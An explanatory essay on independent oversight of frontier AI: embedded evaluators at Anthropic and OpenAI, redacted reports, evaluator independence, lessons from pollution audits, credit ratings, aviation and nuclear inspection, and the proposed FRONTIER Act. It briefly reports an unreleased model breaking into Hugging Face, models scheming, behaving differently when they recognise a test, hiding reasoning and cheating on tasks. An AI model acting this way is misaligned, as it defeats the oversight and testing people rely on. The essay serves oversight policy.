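Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research is a private evaluator that specialises in scheming, meaning AI models that covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught a failure like the one in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

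In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Companies also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

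Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic does not pay them, as METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

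METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive information. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, took the arrangement to mean that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators, which is correct for their conclusions. Within three weeks, it became clear how much Anthropic could remove through redaction.

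On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work had begun on 12 August, before METR's staff had desks at the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and could question researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. The assessment resembled a second-level audit in its length and interviews, but it lacked the model access that this level requires, because METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

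Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which was a subjective estimate. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

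times the earlier rate. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The METR figures are compatible with that statement. They are also compatible with its being wrong, because the plausible range lies on both sides of two. If a threshold depended on that factor, the assessment could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

METR could also compare the public report with the private one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The comparison was valuable because readers of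 the public report could not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private.

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

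Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Protecting commercial secrets can be a good reason to withhold a document from competitors, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from everyone. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government institute read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

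OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring records, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

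Apollo will publish two reports, each stating which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which would itself be informative to readers.

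Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise to give them employee-like access, since each team receives only what its own assessment needs. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for its findings. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little reason to believe the company's statements about them.

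Evaluators also don't need employee-level access for every question. They can check a claim about one training run with the records of that run. But with narrower access, the company chooses which run to open, and evaluators may miss a riskier model elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

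### Money, personal ties and politics

As evaluators became more important, more people questioned their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard an AI catastrophe as one of the most urgent dangers.

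An evaluator who wanted to please a developer would play down a danger, whereas one already convinced that AI could be catastrophic might exaggerate it. Suspecting either bias doesn't show that a particular finding is wrong. But a government may ignore evaluators' warnings if it distrusts their outlook, and the public may ignore reassurances from evaluators it thinks are too friendly with developers.

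Some outside evaluators have personal ties to AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined only after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that the field is small and that people who have worked at a developer know how to test its models. These are fair reasons to hire them, but weaker reasons to let them assess a recent employer. Cooling-off periods like those *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends would help.

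METR's case for independence is stronger on funding. METR says it relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from frontier developers' employees. It does use a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It also has a small contract with a regulator, the European AI Office.

METR depends on developers more for access than for money. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose most of this work. Because METR works by invitation, it would fall short of the top score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence.

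METR's conduct so far suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing a developer publicly. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it deeper access than before. One case is weak evidence, especially since METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It would be stronger evidence if an evaluator publicly rejected a developer's verdict on an important new model and still got access to the next one.

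Embedding auditors in AI companies may compromise their independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so he presumably doesn't want them to work at a distance. Short postings and regular changes of staff would reduce the risk, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

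### Methods that trail the models

Independent evaluators still need tests that work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

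Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. If that is right, hiring more auditors will not be enough, because they would lack an agreed way to tell a safe model from one that only performs well in tests. On this view, redactions prevent readers from checking a report and also deprive other researchers of the evidence they would need to build better methods.

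Models may also react to the person testing them. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. This is a problem for embedded evaluators, whom the model may take for company employees. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

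Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that people who review random samples cannot anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, so a sensible evaluator would combine records of real use with tests of situations that have not yet arisen.

The shortage of people may be harder to overcome. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a job they do not understand. Few nonprofits could assemble such a team for one frontier developer, let alone several.

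### One test for every company

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the same test to every company's public models. METR occasionally evaluates released models without involving their developers. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

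A common test could let readers compare AI agents from different developers. Suppose a laboratory gave two developers' agents the same tasks and found that one cheated in 1% of runs and the other in 50%. Readers could not make this comparison from the developers' own verdicts, because the developers use different thresholds and tests.

Even a low rate of cheating may be unacceptable, depending on the task. An agent that cheated in 1% of runs would do so about ten times in 1,000 tasks, which might be tolerable in routine office work but alarming in a test of another model's safety. Measuring the rate would not set a threshold, so someone would still have to decide how much cheating is too much. A fixed set of tasks also could not show how often an agent cheats in ordinary use, or whether a company's better, unreleased model is misbehaving internally.

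The tester's own interests would matter too. A rival developer would have a reason to give its competitors low scores, and a firm that sold security services would benefit if customers worried about their AI agents. Small choices in scoring would be unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one in the example, but they might produce a narrow one. A second laboratory could check by repeating the test on new tasks.

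### Which reviews lend credit to a threshold

Different kinds of outside review address different doubts. If a developer announces that its model is below its own biology threshold, an outsider could doubt that the company followed its procedure, that the tests found everything the model can do, or that the threshold is strict enough.

| Review | Did the company follow its framework? | Is its verdict on the model right? | Is the threshold strict enough? |
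|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yes, for the records examined | No | No |
| Repeating the developer's tests | Partly | Partly; repeats any flaw in the tests | No |
| New tests by the evaluator's own methods | No | Yes, as far as the methods work | Indirectly, if the model proves dangerous below the threshold |
| Critical review of the developer's risk argument | Partly | Yes, if the reviewer sees the evidence | Yes, if the reviewer judges the remaining risk |
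| Common test of all companies' models | No | Only for what the test measures | No, but shows where companies differ |

Compliance audits, including those that Illinois will require, can confirm only that a company followed its threshold. Repeating the company's tests can reveal a little more, such as a mistake or a selective account of the results. The Frontier Model Forum also expects evaluators to help confirm that the tests measure the relevant abilities effectively, which is more demanding than reproducing the results.

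The two kinds of review that can add real credibility are new tests using the evaluator's own methods and critical reviews of the developer's argument. METR's May review is a good example of the second kind because METR asked whether the risk was low, rather than whether Anthropic had followed its rules. Embedded evaluators can do either kind with better evidence and can include unreleased models. But an evaluator who only checks records gains no authority over the threshold by being embedded.

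A favourable review deserves much less weight if the evaluator could not have published an unfavourable one. METR's and Apollo's agreements allow them to publish unfavourable conclusions, but the public still has to rely on their judgment of the evidence. A reader who distrusts both Anthropic and METR therefore has little reason to be persuaded when the two agree.

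## Evidence from other industries

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, and most outside evaluators of frontier models work at the developer's invitation. Nobody has measured how much either arrangement affects the findings. Economists have measured similar effects among bond-rating agencies and auditors who inspect Indian factories, and management scholars have studied a chemical-industry programme in which companies set their own targets. In aviation, stockbroking and nuclear power, companies and the state have long shared regulatory work, but the evidence from these industries is mostly historical.

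### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution.

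The court had included safeguards. An audit firm could inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Judging by audit prices, these rules seem to have done little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

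The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half, chosen by lot, the researchers replaced the old arrangement. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold the fee. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

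The researchers also back-checked some plants that still chose their own auditors. These auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
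|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but the table shows that assigned auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants where someone else assigned, paid and checked them than at plants that had hired them. The reform therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. This matters for AI because arguments about evaluators' independence often focus on their character and personal ties.

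The plants also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the 0.21 estimate comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

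Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this, because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

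Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money, and one who faced back-checks but still relied on plants for work would profit from a reputation for leniency. A common fund for AI audits would therefore probably achieve little unless somebody repeated part of the auditors' work.

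Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also called for it in national rules, but those rules leave fees to later guidelines and elsewhere allow a project's owner to assign an auditor. Enforcement may be the weaker part. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to ‘supplement’ monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and the boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant.

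The Gujarat reform would be harder to copy for frontier AI. The regulator there had a limit in milligrams and could randomly assign more than thirty audit firms to hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and evaluators, so random assignments would be easy to predict, and there would be too few results to reveal a suspicious cluster just below a threshold.

Back-checks would work for an automated virology test, which a second laboratory can repeat. They would work less well for a judgment such as whether a model can replace a weapons expert, because two honest panels might disagree. Paying evaluators to match a second panel could then encourage them to guess that panel's opinion.

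### Responsible Care and self-set targets

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles today's safety frameworks more closely. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers created it in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress. When the first large study of the programme appeared in 2000, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

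King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* used government data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. It weighted the releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined the programme polluted more than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside it.

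The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look worse. The safer conclusion is that membership showed no sign of speeding up improvement. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without doing better than companies that had promised nothing.

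Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. After correcting for which kinds of company chose to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

The programme's record on accidents looks better. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite evidence that members had fewer accidents than other companies in the early years, but found no such advantage between 1995 and 2010. The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. If that is right, developers' own thresholds should work better against model theft, which hurts the developer directly, than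 against a model's help with a pathogen, which mostly hurts strangers.

Outsiders had trouble checking what members did. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 of the members' facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to disclose. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the calls in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

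The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

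These two results are the closest we have to a test of adding a compliance audit to self-set goals, and they are discouraging for the audits that Illinois will require. The certifiers examined management practices, which can be orderly even when a company's target is undemanding. Certification may also have come too late to show an effect, because government regulation had largely caught up with the programme by 2002.

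In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from government or campaign groups. He cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The later studies of emissions and accidents give that description little support.

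Nobody could currently repeat this research on frontier AI. King and Lenox needed hundreds of companies outside the programme and a public inventory of the emissions that all large plants had to report. Most leading AI developers have adopted safety frameworks, which leaves almost no comparison group, and there is no similar inventory of how much danger each model adds.

### When the borrower pays for the rating

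Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

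S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, the cases where an agency would be most tempted to please the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. But Jiang and colleagues compared the agencies with each other, so the change does not by itself show whether S&P's earlier or later ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

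The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the system in which issuers pay for their own credit ratings. Its paper *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that these ratings are less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

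That is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that they set the grades at the right level, which a threshold depends on. If an agency rated every bond one grade too high, its ranking would still be correct, but some bonds would wrongly qualify as safe. An AI evaluator could likewise rank five models correctly by danger and still clear one that it should have stopped.

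A rating can matter even if no law refers to it. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studies the first ratings of corporate bonds, which John Moody published in 1909. When he rated a railroad's bonds lower than their market price implied, their yields rose, meaning that investors demanded a higher return to hold them. Those investors stood to lose their own money. An AI developer's customers have less reason to punish a poor safety rating, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers.

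Who pays also seems to affect what private auditors report when they inspect factories for clothing brands and other large buyers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had inspected the factory before, or when the team had less training.

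These patterns are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody repeated the inspections to find the true number of violations. A factory may have corrected its faults before an auditor returned. The repeat-visit result still supports rotating evaluators who work inside AI companies, though Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where a client's business takes time to learn. Fixed terms of two or three years, with a public body choosing each successor, might be a reasonable compromise.

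### Boeing's judgment under a government standard

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that an external threshold can fail if the company decides how it applies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards for aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, so they classed the hazard as less than catastrophic.

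Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with US prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

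The FAA's strictest requirements applied only to failures classified as potentially catastrophic, so the classification mattered as much as the standard. A government threshold for biological weapons would have the same weakness if the developer decided which tests were relevant and how to interpret them. The FAA's power to punish did not prevent the disaster either, because the agency lacked the information it needed to act.

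The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and commercial flying became extremely safe during that time. One failure does not show that delegation generally makes aircraft more dangerous. Investigators can also test engineers' assumptions against a large record of flights and incidents. After two 737 MAX crashes within five months, they could identify the faulty system and Boeing could redesign it. An AI developer that wrongly judged its model to be below a threshold might get no such warning, or might get one only after irreversible harm.

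### FINRA and the power to expel

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel those who break the rules. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it and must approve its rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, public members must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but some still worry that public members may develop their own conflicts of interest.

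FINRA's main advantage over the early Responsible Care programme is that a broker can hardly do business with the public without belonging to FINRA. Expulsion is therefore a severe penalty, and the SEC can step in if FINRA is too lenient.

It is hard to measure how well self-regulation by FINRA works because almost every American broker is a member, which leaves researchers no obvious comparison group. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud. The SEC also examined Madoff's business and missed the fraud, so the case is a poor argument for replacing self-regulation with direct government control.

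FINRA can expel one of its more than 3,000 member firms without much effect on the market. A similar body for frontier AI could hardly expel one of the three or four leading developers without disrupting businesses and government agencies that use its models, and the developer would know this.

FINRA's inspectors can also check a broker's records against its clients' accounts, while frontier AI has no equally settled way to measure danger. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that AI systems keep changing, so a certificate may soon be out of date, and that tests of frontier models would produce national-security secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

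### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It inspects each nuclear plant with teams that include staff from other companies, and gives its findings to the plant's operator without publishing them. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox summarise, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

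Rees attributed much of this success to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to disclose its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO's inspectors therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment. Responsible Care had no similar threat behind it at first, and competition law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

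This account rests on a history of one industry and lacks a comparison group of plants that went without inspections. Better equipment, stricter government rules and the shock of Three Mile Island must also have contributed. Rees's explanation is still plausible because it fits both the failure of Responsible Care's gentler methods and the behaviour of Gujarat's plants, which cleaned up mainly where they faced a serious penalty.

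Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, all of which could suffer if one of them caused a disaster. But regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so they could share lessons without losing customers to each other. AI developers are competing for the same customers, so they would be less willing to open their models to one another's inspectors. The European Union's AI Office could back up the industry's own inspections by threatening to restrict a model, while American states can mostly threaten fines.

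Nuclear inspectors also have many years of operating records to learn from, while frontier AI has few releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that lax checks let through a catastrophe in 1% of releases and strict checks in 0.1%. The chance of 50 releases without a catastrophe would be

lax checks: 0.99^50 = 61%

strict checks: 0.999^50 = 95%

Fifty safe releases would thus be only about 1.6 times as likely under the strict checks as under the lax ones. Near misses would be more informative because they are more common, but only if developers reported them consistently. Otherwise, the company that looked hardest for problems would appear to be the most dangerous.

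## The 2026 proposals to move the judgment outside the company

In 2026, members of Congress and the heads of three leading developers called for people outside the company to help judge whether frontier models are safe. Their proposals are evidence of what people close to the industry think self-set thresholds lack. The proposals differ on who should judge and whether an unfavourable verdict could stop a release. The most detailed, a bill called the FRONTIER Act, would still let developers write their own thresholds.

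### From a 300-page draft to a bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its rules for frontier models closely followed the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also included independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would need a government licence to oversee frontier developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that CAISI, the government's main testing centre, would have issued the licences. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

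The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override, according to King, who supports the later bill. Obernolte and Trahan then cut the draft down to its rules on catastrophic risk. On 23 July, they and four colleagues from both parties introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

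### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the state laws. A company's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
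| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

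A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. King points out that a research company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion without counting as large or very large, so nobody would have to audit it. He would require a company to meet only one of the tests.

King also objects that officials could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms may let a smaller training run produce an equally dangerous model. He would prefer a second trigger based on benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses.

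### Who would set the threshold

The bill requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines the scale of a catastrophe much as California's law does. As in the state laws, the developer decides which abilities would make a catastrophe too likely and whether to release the model.

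The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary would then review every year. The requirements must address every subject that a framework covers, including thresholds. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could require all developers to act once a model gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen, or could require only that each company describe its thresholds clearly. The bill's effect on thresholds therefore depends heavily on the Under Secretary, who has not yet been appointed.

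The bill sets a baseline by letting a developer disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model would have given it too. This would prevent some of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

The yearly compliance audit is similar to the one in Illinois, and the developer again chooses and pays the auditor. The penalties are heavier than in the states because each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $1 million. But a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be less than 4% of its revenue. The company could still be willing to pay that to keep a valuable model on the market.

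### The licensed assessor

The adequacy assessment is the bill's main departure from current law. A very large developer must give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use. It must report at least every six months, and send an extra report within a week of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

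The procedure would fix some problems outside evaluators have faced. An IVO would have to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company would have less opportunity to soften the wording first. The developer could still redact the public version, but officials could read the full report and review redactions that seemed too broad. Nobody in government had that power when Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research.

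An IVO would have less power over the developer's decisions. If it finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has a week after that to state whether the response is adequate. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, and an unfavourable opinion doesn't stop a release. However, the Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, so they could add that requirement.

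The independence rules are also mixed. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. But each developer would choose its own IVO, as factories in Gujarat once chose their pollution auditors. The bill includes something like only one of the reforms that made those auditors more honest, the back-checks. It would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Such checks would be more effective if the Under Secretary had to order some of them at random.

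The bill also shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would take on the work, but this shield removes one of the stronger reasons for an assessor to be strict. The main reasons left are protecting its reputation and keeping its licence.

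### When benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO needs a standard against which to judge a developer's safeguards. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One simple way to write this is

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The safeguards would be acceptable as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 2%. An assessor who valued the benefits at only $20 billion would put the limit at 0.2%.

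This standard would make somebody consider how likely a catastrophe is, a question companies have mostly avoided in their frameworks. But two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts about the same model because they disagree about its usefulness. The limit on risk also rises with the benefits, so a more useful model may be allowed to be more dangerous. Drug regulators accept similar trade-offs, but a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the risk, while many victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the model that helped cause it.

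Comparing total benefits with total risk has a further weakness. Suppose the model in the example had a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe. Its expected harm would be $50 billion, well below its benefits, so its safeguards would be acceptable under the definition. Suppose also that another safeguard, costing $1 billion, would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to $10 billion. Adding it would be worthwhile, but the developer would meet the definition without it. A better rule would also require any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents.

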